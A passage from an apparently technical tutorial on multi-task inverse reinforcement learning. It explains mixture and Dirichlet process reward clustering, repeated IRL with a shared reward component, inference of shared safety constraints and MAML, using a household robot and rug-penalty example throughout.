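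Complete pooling does worse still. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018) mixed 25 demonstrations of an aggressive driver, who cuts in front of other cars, with 25 of an evasive driver, who keeps away from them. Maximum entropy IRL fitted one reward to all 50 and produced a driver who was neither aggressive nor evasive.

A *mixture prior* replaces the single bell curve with several:

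$$p(R\mid\psi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,p_k(R)$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the share of homes in group $k$, and $p_k$ is the distribution of rewards within that group. With one normal distribution for each group, Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability that the reading of −7 came from a careful owner. The estimate becomes −9.3, and the expected squared error over all homes falls to about 1.4.

If the manufacturer knew each owner's camp, it could learn two separate priors. Usually nobody has recorded the camps, so the method has to infer them and their rewards together.

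### A known number of groups

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, gave the example of a driver who heads safely to the shop one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Their method treats each trajectory as a task of its own. It assumes that all members of a group have exactly the same reward weights $\theta_k$, and the user chooses the number of groups $K$ beforehand. Starting from random weights, expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps:

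1. Compute the probability that trajectory $m$ belongs to group $k$, given the current rewards:

$$z_{mk}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(D_m\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_j\rho_j\,P(D_m\mid\theta_j)}$$

2. Set each share $\rho_k$ to the average of $z_{mk}$ over all trajectories, and run IRL once for each group, with trajectory $m$ counting in proportion to $z_{mk}$.

The second step is ordinary single-task IRL with weighted data, so almost any IRL method will do. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven.

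Given a new trajectory, the robot uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each group, with the shares $\rho_k$ as the prior. It then averages the groups' rewards, weighted by these probabilities, and plans using that average. If the trajectory doesn't distinguish the groups, the robot is again averaging opposite rewards. This is still the best it can do in expectation, but it may lead to behaviour that neither group wants.

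In one test, two experts crossed a small grid, one avoiding puddles and the other ignoring them. With $K$ set to 5, the method returned two distinct policies and three duplicates, so the extra groups did no harm. In another test, a person imitated four kinds of driver on a simulated motorway, including some who avoided every car and others who hit every car. The learner then received a new recording of one of these kinds of driver. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found that clustering the earlier recordings made much better use of them than pooling them all, and also beat learning from the new recording alone.

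A wrong $K$ is sometimes harmful. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that too few groups can force distinct behaviours into one distorted reward, and too many can split a single behaviour. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) varied the true number of rewards from one to six in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Fixing $K$ at 2 or 5 made imitation worse when the true number was different.

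EM can find the wrong groups even with the right $K$, because it can stop at a local optimum. Rajasekaran and colleagues gave EM the correct number of groups, two, but it often put all the drivers in one. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, proposed a better starting point, found by clustering the demonstrations by their features before fitting rewards.

### An unknown number of groups

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) lets the data determine the number of groups by using a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that puts no limit on that number.

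One can derive this prior from a finite mixture, as Bighashdel and colleagues do. Start with $K$ groups whose shares have a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter $\alpha/K$. If $n_k$ of the first $M$ trajectories are in group $k$, the next one joins that group with probability $(n_k+\alpha/K)/(M+\alpha)$. Now let $K$ grow without limit. The term $\alpha/K$ vanishes for any group that already has members, but the empty groups together keep a fixed share of the probability:

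$$P(\text{existing group }k)=\frac{n_k}{M+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new group})=\frac{\alpha}{M+\alpha}$$

This is the *Chinese restaurant process*, named after customers who tend to join crowded tables but sometimes start a new one. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how often a new group forms. With $\alpha=1$, the expected number of groups among a thousand homes, before observing any behaviour, is about 7.5. Each new group's reward comes from a *base distribution*. Choi and Kim mostly used a normal distribution with a mean and variance set by hand.

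Suppose nine homes have supplied one trajectory each. Six are in a group with a rug penalty of 0, and three are in a group with a penalty of 2. A tenth owner steers the robot round the rug. Let $\alpha=1$ and, for simplicity, let a new group have a penalty of 0, 2 or 10 with equal probability. The table compares a detour in the first room, which is worthwhile if the penalty is above 1, with a detour in the second, which is worthwhile if it is above 5.

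| | Group with $c=0$ | Group with $c=2$ | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members so far | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Prior probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of a detour in the first room | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Posterior after that detour | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood of a detour in the second room | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| Posterior after that detour | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A detour in the first room fits an existing group well enough, so the tenth home probably belongs to that group. A detour in the second room fits neither group, so the robot concludes that this is a new kind of owner. A single normal prior centred between the two groups would have pulled the estimate of this owner's reward towards them.

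The full calculation has to consider every possible grouping, so Choi and Kim sample from the posterior instead:

1. Start with some grouping and one reward per group.
2. Take each trajectory out of its group in turn and propose a group for it with the restaurant probabilities. If the proposal is a new group, draw its reward from the base distribution.
3. Accept the move with probability $\min\{1,\,P(D_m\mid r_{\text{proposed}})/P(D_m\mid r_{\text{current}})\}$. A move to a better-fitting reward always succeeds, and a move to a worse one sometimes does.
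4. For each group, propose a small change to its reward, mostly in the direction that makes its members' behaviour and the prior more probable, with some random noise. Accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.
5. Repeat from step 2, and store the groupings and rewards as samples.

Step 4 avoids a complete IRL run, and in their gridworld the sampler converged much faster than EM.

The stored samples then serve as the prior for a new trajectory $D$. For one sample, Choi and Kim estimate the new reward as

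$$\hat r=\frac1Z\left[\alpha\,P(D\mid\tilde r)\,\tilde r+\sum_k n_k\,P(D\mid r_k)\,r_k\right]$$

where $Z$ makes the weights add up to one, and $\tilde r$ is the most probable reward given the new trajectory and the base distribution alone. With many samples, the sum over groups is an average over them. Unlike the EM version, this allows for a reward that no earlier demonstrator had.

The formula is an approximation that overestimates the probability of a new group, because it uses the likelihood under the group's best-fitting reward instead of the average likelihood over the base distribution. For the detour in the first room, this raises the probability of a new group from 17% to 23% and the estimated penalty from 2.3 to 3.5. The gap between the best and average likelihoods can be far larger when there are many reward weights to fit.

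### How well the groups come out

Choi and Kim's clearest comparison uses three drivers on a simulated motorway, with three trajectories each. The table gives the average loss in value from acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one.

| Method | Loss on the demonstrations | Loss on a new trajectory | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory alone | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
| EM, $K=3$ | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
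| EM, $K=6$ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of groups, because it tended to merge drivers who wanted different things. The Dirichlet process reduced the loss by a quarter to a third compared with using no other data, a much smaller gain than the comparison with EM suggests. In the gridworld, with very few trajectories per demonstrator, grouping brought no clear gain because the groups were unreliable.

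Katupilla and Lakshminath later rebuilt the sampler. They tested it on ObjectWorld, a ten-by-ten grid where one type of expert seeks red objects and avoids blue ones, and the other does the reverse. They measured the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random one. The sampler scored 1.000 after 500 sweeps through the data, and maximum entropy IRL scored 0.000.

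That baseline always gets that score because it has only one group. The test was easier than it sounds because the grid happened to contain no blue objects, so one expert sought red and the other avoided it. The result also depends on when the run stops. Another run with the same settings had three groups and a score of 0.458 after 300 sweeps.

With three types of expert, the score was 0.58 on the first grid and 0.48 on a second. Katupilla and Lakshminath report that the sampler found the right number of groups in every run, but they also say that on the second grid it found three for a while and then kept merging two of them, because those two types behaved too similarly on that map. More computation wouldn't fix this, since the prior can only separate rewards that lead to visibly different behaviour.

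When Katupilla and Lakshminath split the work across processors, the score was still 0.905 with two, but it fell to 0.140 with eight and 0.035 with sixteen. The merging step treated groups from different processors as the same only if their reward weights agreed to within a millionth, so with sixteen processors the program produced 16 to 18 groups, although there were only two types of expert. The researchers suggest updating the rewards in one central place, which should remove the problem.

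Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, tested a version closer to practical work. They had watched people in a farm's packing shed sort onions either by inspecting them one at a time or by rolling many over at once, which is faster but less accurate. A simulated robot arm demonstrated both techniques. Their method makes the distribution of trajectories within each group as random as the data allow, as in maximum entropy IRL. It also favors dividing the demonstrations unevenly among groups, which keeps the number of groups small.

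The new method learned more accurate rewards than either Choi and Kim's method or EM. It found two groups in most runs and one in a few. The differences in sorting performance were small. Of twelve blemished onions, the one-at-a-time expert removed four, the new method three, EM three and Choi and Kim's method two. The new method's policy also sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, because the method had given too little weight to the feature that discourages this.

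The inferred number of groups is unreliable. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that when a Dirichlet process mixture is fit to data from a single normal distribution, the posterior probability that there is only one group goes to 0 as the data grow. Their later paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), proves that a wide class of such models fails to converge to the true number. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) reports that these models usually add a few small extra groups, and recommends a prior over finite numbers of groups when the true number is known to be finite.

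Rajasekaran and colleagues may have run into this. In a car simulator, their method split two driving styles into five groups, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. They attribute the three small groups to inconsistent demonstrations, which is also plausible. A few stray groups do little harm when predicting a reward, but a manufacturer should not treat the number of groups as the number of customer types.

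### What the groups could learn from one another

Gleave and Habryka object that both EM and the Dirichlet process reduce the problem to several single-task ones and so don't exploit similarities between reward functions. All members of a group get the same reward, which is complete pooling on a smaller scale, and no information passes between groups. Choi and Kim's groups share a base distribution, but its mean and variance are fixed, so data from one group can't change what the robot expects the next group's reward to be.

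The test on the video game *Mario Bros.* shows both problems. The four players differed in whether they liked collecting coins and killing enemies, but all of them wanted to reach the end of the level. The method had to learn this shared aim separately for every group. One player killed enemies but avoided coins, and the method split that player's three trajectories between two groups, with coin weights of −1.00 and −0.42. The two weights could easily be estimates of the same taste, but a model without variation inside groups has to treat them as either different or identical.

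A hierarchical prior over the groups would address both. For each reward weight, it adds a level above the groups and some variation below them:

$$\mu,\sigma\sim p(\psi),\qquad r_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad R_m\sim\mathcal N(r_k,\tau^2)\ \text{ for trajectory } m \text{ in group } k$$

Setting $\tau=0$ and fixing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gives Choi and Kim's model. Keeping only one group gives the normal model with partial pooling. In between, the robot could learn a narrow prior for the value of finishing a level, on which the players agree, and a wide one for coins. A fifth kind of player would then start with the common aim already in place. The difficulty is that $\sigma$ describes how groups differ, and four groups say little about that, however many trajectories each contains. (Katupilla and Lakshminath propose a hierarchical prior too, but over $\alpha$, which would help with the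 number of groups and not with their rewards.)

In Bighashdel and colleagues' method, all groups share a neural network that turns the raw description of a state into features, and each group has its own weights on those features. The method clearly outperformed both EM and Choi and Kim's method, by the most where the true reward was not a weighted sum of the given features. Those two methods can only represent such sums, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing and how much from a more flexible reward.

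All these models also assume that a demonstrator pursues one reward from start to finish. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) drops this assumption and assigns a reward to each step. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups trajectories by how similar the behaviour looks and fits the rewards afterwards, which removes the need to choose $K$. For the household robot, this could put two owners with the same rug penalty in different groups, since they may steer it quite differently if their rooms differ.

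## A fixed component that every task shares

The strictest way to model a common aim, such as the *Mario* players' wish to finish the level, is to assume that it is exactly the same in every task, and that the system already knows everything that differs. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this assumption makes possible. They write the reward in each task as

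$$Y=\theta_\star+R$$

A designer writes the task reward $R$ for the system. The system has to infer the other part, $\theta_\star$, which is what the person cares about in every task, such as safety, courtesy or cost.

Their example is a self-driving car that has to parallel park. $R$ rewards the car for ending up in the space, which is easy to specify. But a car that maximises $R$ alone may box in its neighbours. $\theta_\star$ covers the penalty for boxing people in and the rest of what makes someone a good driver, which is hard to write down. For the household robot, $R$ could be the penalty for time spent on a particular errand and $\theta_\star$ the owner's rug penalty.

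In the hierarchical model, $\theta_\star$ has zero variance between tasks, so complete pooling is the right way to estimate this component. Anything the system learns about $\theta_\star$ while parking also applies on the motorway.

### What no set of tasks can reveal

Amin and colleagues call two candidates $\theta$ and $\theta'$ *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task. They prove that, when the reward depends only on the state, two candidates are equivalent exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state.

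If two candidates $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by a constant, they have the same optimal policies in every task, because the constant changes every policy's discounted return by the same amount. This relies on tasks that never end. The robot's errand ends at the table, so a bonus for every step would favour the longer route. Any other difference changes the optimal policies for some task. Suppose $\theta-\theta'$ is not constant and choose the task reward $R=-\theta'$. Under $\theta'$, the total reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. Under $\theta$, the total reward is $\theta-\theta'$, which is lower in some state $i$ than in some other state $j$. If the agent can either stay in $i$ or move to $j$, staying is optimal under $\theta'$ but not under $\theta$.

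That is far less ambiguity than a single task leaves. The ambiguity from potential shaping disappears because $\theta_\star$ depends on the state alone and has to fit environments with different transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for experts who choose with some randomness. A learned reward carries over to all slightly changed dynamics and to any safety limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

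### Choosing tasks to find the shared part

If the system can choose the tasks, it can find $\theta_\star$ by binary search. Amin and colleagues do this in a single environment, where one reference state has a reward of 0 and no exit. In every other state, the person can stay forever or move to the reference state. They stay in state $s$ if $\theta_\star(s)+R(s)$ is positive and leave if it is negative, so each demonstration shows whether $\theta_\star(s)$ is above or below $-R(s)$.

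The search starts with the range from −1 to 1 and sets $R(s)=0$. If the person stays, $\theta_\star(s)$ is between 0 and 1, and the next task uses $R(s)=-0.5$. Each demonstration halves the range for every state at once. After $t$ demonstrations, the midpoint is within $2^{-t}$ of the truth, which gives the $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bound. Seven demonstrations are therefore enough for an accuracy of 0.01, however many states there are.

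Changing the environment while leaving $R$ at zero also works. If the rug penalty is between 0 and 10, the manufacturer can start with a room where the break-even penalty is 5, then move the furniture to change the break-even penalty to 2.5 or 7.5.

The proof assumes that each demonstration reveals what the person would do from every state, and that the person never makes a mistake. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and the search cannot backtrack.

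*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. The expert follows a softmax rule and supplies ordinary trajectories. The learner picks the environment for each trajectory from a fixed list, and the reward is the same in every environment. The learner first takes the environments in turn, then picks the one that would add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper measures this information by a curvature, as in the rug example, where an owner with a penalty of 5 revealed far more in the second room than in the first.

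Villin and colleagues proved that, once the warm-up is long enough, the worst shortfall across the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the list, some error can remain no matter how much data is collected, if good behaviour there depends on something that none of the listed environments reveals.

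The experiments used sets of 100 random mazes with the same rewards at the goals. When the learner chose which mazes to see, it did as well with 20 trajectories as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal. These are useful because an expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the cells within reach are equally good.

In another test, the environments were unevenly diverse and each method got 100 trajectories. The worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 with active choice, 0.196 when taking the environments in turn, and 0.244 when learning from only one. Active choice did not help when all the environments revealed the same information. The version that performed best skipped the warm-up, so the theorem does not cover it. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly.

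### When the system has to take tasks as they come

A household robot usually can't choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks. The goal changes from identifying $\theta_\star$ to limiting how often the system makes a serious mistake. The system proposes a policy for each task, and if the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$, the person objects and demonstrates what they would have done.

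A policy enters the calculation only through its *occupancy vector* $x$, which lists the discounted share of time it spends in each state. Its value is $(\theta_\star+R)\cdot x$. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for $\theta_\star$ in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every $\theta$ with entries between −1 and 1.
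2. In each task, act as if the ellipsoid's centre $c$ were the true $\theta_\star$, and call the resulting occupancy vector $x$.
3. If the person doesn't object, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
4. If they do, they reveal their own occupancy vector $x^\star$. Keep only the half of the ellipsoid where $(\theta-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)\ge0$, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around that half.

The cut in step 4 follows from two inequalities. The person objected, so their policy is better than the system's by more than $\varepsilon$ under the true reward. The system chose the best policy for $c$, so the person's policy can't be better under $c$:

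$$(\theta_\star+R)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon,\qquad (c+R)\cdot(x^\star-x)\le 0$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $R$:

$$(\theta_\star-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon$$

The true $\theta_\star$ is therefore always in the half that the algorithm keeps.

To bound the number of mistakes, Amin and colleagues compare volumes. Each cut goes through the centre, and by a standard result it multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume can't shrink forever, because a cut never removes a candidate close to the truth. Any removed $\theta$ has $(\theta-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)<0$, which together with the last inequality gives

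$$\varepsilon<(\theta_\star-\theta)\cdot(x^\star-x)\le 2\max_s|\theta_\star(s)-\theta(s)|$$

The factor 2 appears because the entries of each occupancy vector add up to at most 1. So every removed candidate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in some state, and the ellipsoid always contains a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$. (The radius is not $\varepsilon/2$ because $\theta_\star$ may lie in a corner of the starting cube.) The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt d$. Comparing the two volumes gives

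$$\text{mistakes}\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}=O\left(d^2\log\frac d\varepsilon\right)$$

With ten unknown values and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this allows about 1,070 mistakes, however many errands the robot does. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is the number of features rather than the number of states.

The lower bound shows that some mistakes are unavoidable. An adversary asks about one coordinate of $\theta_\star$ at a time and sets $R$ so that, given everything the system has seen, either answer is equally likely to be right. A round of $d$ such questions causes about $d/2$ mistakes and halves the remaining uncertainty, so there are about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds and $\Omega(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$ mistakes in total. For ten values and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the constants in the proof guarantee only about five mistakes, far fewer than 1,070.

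*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) later replaced $d^2$ with $d$ for a closely related problem. Its algorithm's total shortfall over $T$ tasks grows at most in proportion to $d\ln T$. However, this bound increases with the number of tasks, though slowly, and the algorithm sees what the person does in every task, not only after a mistake.

People demonstrate trajectories rather than occupancy vectors, and a person who starts the task afresh may never reach the situation in which the system went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over from that state, and the algorithm averages a batch of such corrections before it makes a cut. This increases the bound on mistakes by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

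### What one wrong task reward does

The paper contains no experiments, so its guarantees depend on its premises. One premise is that the person acts on exactly the $R$ the system received. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built inverse reward design on the opposite assumption, that a designer's written reward is often incomplete.

Suppose the person really acts on $R+\delta$. The first inequality becomes $(\theta_\star+R+\delta)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon$, while the second stays as it was, since the system still plans with $R$. Subtracting now gives

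$$(\theta_\star-c)\cdot(x^\star-x)>\varepsilon-\delta\cdot(x^\star-x)$$

If $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ in every state, the right-hand side can't fall below zero and the cut is still safe. With a larger error, the left-hand side may be negative, which puts $\theta_\star$ in the half the algorithm discards.

The rug example shows this. The only unknown is the penalty $c$, so the ellipsoid is an interval and the cut halves it. Suppose the true penalty is 2, the starting range is 0 to 10, and the tolerance is one point. The stated task reward subtracts 1 per step. One evening the owner is in no hurry, so the reward should subtract only 0.2 per step, but nobody tells the robot. Every route across the room covers two rug squares.

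| Errand | Extra steps in the detour | Robot's estimate of $c$ | Robot | Owner | Range left for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 12 | 5 | crosses | goes round | 5 to 10 |
| Normal day | 8 | 7.5 | goes round | crosses | 5 to 7.5 |
| Normal day | 8 | 6.25 | goes round | crosses | 5 to 6.25 |
| Normal day | 8 | 5.63 | goes round | crosses | 5 to 5.63 |

On the quiet evening, the owner loses 2.4 points by taking the detour and would lose 4 by crossing, so they go round. The robot thinks the detour loses them 12 points, so it concludes that the penalty must be at least 5, which rules out the true value from then on. $R$ is correct on all the normal days, and each one moves the estimate towards 5, but the estimate can never go lower. In a room where the break-even penalty is 4, the robot will make the same mistake for as long as it works there. Without the quiet evening, it would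 have made only a limited number of mistakes.

In more than one dimension, the new ellipsoid extends slightly past the cut, so a $\theta_\star$ just on the wrong side may still lie inside it. The algorithm has no step for recovering a $\theta_\star$ that lies further out. A designer who saw more mistakes than the bound allows could infer that some premise is false, but not which task caused the problem.

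A change in $\theta_\star$ has the same effect. If the owner cares less about rugs one day, the difference enters the inequality exactly as $\delta$ does. The assumption that the shared part never changes therefore matters as much as the assumption that $R$ is right.

The damage is permanent because the algorithm treats each demonstration as proof. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* also covers suboptimal demonstrations, with a bound that grows only with the square root of their total shortfall. A demonstration given for a different $R$ looks suboptimal under the stated $R$, so this guarantee should limit the harm from a single bad task. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) gives bounds that hold even with corrupted feedback and don't grow with the number of tasks, but only for action sets with a particular combinatorial structure. In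 Villin and colleagues' method, misjudging how random the expert is adds an error proportional to the expert's shortfall.

### Constraints instead of penalties

Because $\theta_\star$ is added to $R$, a high enough reward for parking quickly will outweigh courtesy, and the car will box in other drivers. Some shared requirements are better described as constraints, which forbid certain states or behaviour regardless of the task reward.

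In a single task, a constraint often has the same effect as a penalty of the right size, but that size depends on the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions worth 0 and 2 and a rule that the expert may take the better one at most 75% of the time. The rule lowers how often a softmax expert takes the better action from 88% to 75%. A learner that ignores the rule infers a difference of 1.1 between the actions instead of 2. If the rule is then lifted, the learner still predicts 75% instead of 88%.

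In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use expert demonstrations to infer a safety constraint that all tasks share. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They assume that the reward $r^k$ and expert demonstrations are available for each task $k$, and that all tasks have the same dynamics and constraint. If a policy could get more reward than the expert by doing something the expert avoids, the constraint probably forbids that behaviour.

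Their method is a game between one policy per task and a single constraint player:

1. For each task, train a policy to earn as much reward as the current constraint permits.
2. Compare the states these policies visit with the states the experts visit, over all tasks together. Choose the constraint that penalises the policies most relative to the experts.
3. Repeat with the new constraint.

In symbols, where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ along a trajectory of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E^k$ is the expert for task $k$, the game is

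$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the constraint function, and $\lambda^k$ is the penalty weight for violating it, which increases until the policy for task $k$ satisfies the constraint. Each task has its own penalty weight, so all tasks can share the same constraint even though their penalties differ.

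With only one task, the learned constraint tends to forbid too much. An expert who carries cups from the kitchen to the table visits only a narrow strip of the house. The learner's policy is usually somewhat random, so it visits everything within reach. The easiest way to tell the expert from the learner is to forbid every state outside the strip, which makes the robot useless for any other errand. An expert on another errand walks through some of those states, which shows they are allowed.

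To identify the constraint completely, the system would need as many independent expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and the constraint would have to reduce the expert's reward in each task. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If the tasks are random draws from one distribution and there are enough of them, the learned constraint is nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks. For a thousand candidate constraints and an error within a tenth of the length of an episode, the inequality in their proof requires about 2,100 tasks. Because the result covers only the average, the learned constraint could still be unsafe in a rare, dangerous task.

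The experiments used far fewer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze whose walls it could walk through, with a one-point penalty for each step inside a wall. The learner saw the experts' routes but not the walls. A constraint learned from a single goal contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed, presumably because each one blocks the routes to the other goals. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round of the game.

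In simpler tests with one task, the learner knew the form of the constraint and had to find a speed limit or a boundary line. After ten rounds, its error was 0.006 for the speed limit and less than 0.001 for the boundary. An earlier method by Chou and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues had to adapt for long tasks, had errors of 0.25 and 0.31. Much of the learner's accuracy came from knowing the form of the constraint, since a learner that fits only one number or one line has little room to infer constraints that don't exist.

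### When the task rewards are wrong or unknown

Kim and colleagues' method depends on correct task rewards for the same reason that Amin and colleagues' does. Suppose an owner avoids the hallway on one errand because a child is asleep, and the stated reward omits this reason. The robot's policy takes the hallway, the owner doesn't, and the constraint player marks the hallway as forbidden for every task. Unlike the ellipsoid, this method can recover, but only if owners use the hallway on other errands, since those trips are evidence against the false constraint.

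The opposite error, rejecting the true constraint, is harder to undo. As written, the algorithm first discards every candidate constraint that any expert violates, so one careless demonstration can rule out the true constraint for all tasks. The neural network version fits its constraint by regression, so one bad expert among many should matter much less.

Most newer methods still rely on a known reward. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its method learns a model of the dynamics, uses it to generate variations on the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats these as examples of what is forbidden. On simulated robots, this led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from stored data. But if the reward is wrong, some of these variations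 are not actually better, and the method learns to forbid harmless behaviour.

Shah and colleagues infer the shared constraint and the rewards together. In their grid world, one kind of expert likes grass and another likes rocks, and neither can enter water. The method uses EM to group the trajectories, fits a reward to each group, and then forbids unvisited cells one at a time, as long as each one makes the demonstrations as a whole noticeably more probable. Its mean squared error for the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume a single known reward.

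Modelling the experts as two groups with different tastes contributed little to that result. Over 50 runs with different demonstrations, the error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The method also forbade some harmless cells that neither group had visited. When the rewards are unknown, an avoided cell may be forbidden or merely unpopular, and Shah and colleagues separate the two cases with a threshold that the user must set.

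### A constraint that depends on the demonstrator's body

Even with correct rewards and plenty of tasks, the learned constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone driving through a forest. The true constraint is to never hit a tree, but a safe driver also avoids any state in which a crash is inevitable, such as heading for a tree at high speed from a few metres away. The demonstrations therefore fit both constraints. Qadri and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the game learns the larger set, which includes every state where a crash is inevitable.

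That set depends on the vehicle. They trained the method of Kim and colleagues on about 200 tasks in which a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. For an agile car, the forbidden region nearly matched the obstacle. For a clumsy car, which turned and changed speed less well, it was considerably larger. A constraint learned from the clumsy car would make the agile one avoid places where it is safe. But a constraint learned from a car that can always swerve or stop in time is just the obstacle, and a clumsy car can plan around that using its own dynamics.

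Adding more tasks does not help, since the proof holds for any number of tasks with the same dynamics. This matters for later uses of the method, such as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which uses it to train functions that keep a controller away from unsafe states. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids.

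## A starting point learned for fast adaptation

Every model so far describes what the tasks share in terms of rewards, such as a typical rug penalty, a group with its own penalty, or a set of forbidden cells. That becomes difficult when a neural network computes the reward from camera images, because the network may have thousands of parameters and none of them stands for rugs. Training a network always starts from some set of parameters, usually random ones. A system can instead use its source tasks, the tasks it has already seen, to find starting parameters from which a little training on a new task leads to a good reward. These starting parameters take the place of the shared prior. This is a form of *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks so that a system can learn a new one from little data.

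### Training for the result after adaptation

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known way to find such a starting point. Their method, MAML, works with any model that gradient descent can train. Let $\theta$ be the starting parameters and $L_i$ the loss on task $i$, which measures how badly the model fits that task's data. MAML repeats four steps:

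1. Draw a batch of source tasks and split the data of each into a training part and a held-out part.
2. For each task, take one or a few gradient steps from $\theta$ on the training part. With one step of size $\alpha$, this *inner update* gives the adapted parameters $\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$.
3. Compute the loss of each $\phi_i$ on the held-out part of its task.
4. Change $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the sum of these held-out losses. This is the *outer update*:

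$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{held-out}}\left(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right)$$

For a new task, the system needs only the inner update.

Training one network on all the source tasks together also gives a starting point for fine-tuning, but it optimizes the parameters to fit those tasks on average before any adaptation. MAML optimizes them only for how well they fit after adaptation.

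Two homes show the difference. In home A, the true rug weight is 0 and the demonstrations are informative, so let the loss be $\frac12\theta^2$. In home B, the true weight is −10 and the demonstrations reveal little, so let the loss be $\frac{0.1}{2}(\theta+10)^2$. With a step size of 0.9, one gradient step removes 90% of the error in home A but only 9% in home B.

| | Starting point | Home A after one step (truth 0) | Home B after one step (truth −10) |
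|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| MAML | −8.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |

Average training starts close to home A because home A's loss is steeper. MAML starts close to home B because only home A's demonstrations will correct a bad start. MAML's starting point is therefore a very poor guess about home A before any demonstration. If the two losses were equally steep, both methods would start at −5. With a single reward weight, then, MAML helps only when tasks differ in how quickly their data correct the estimate.

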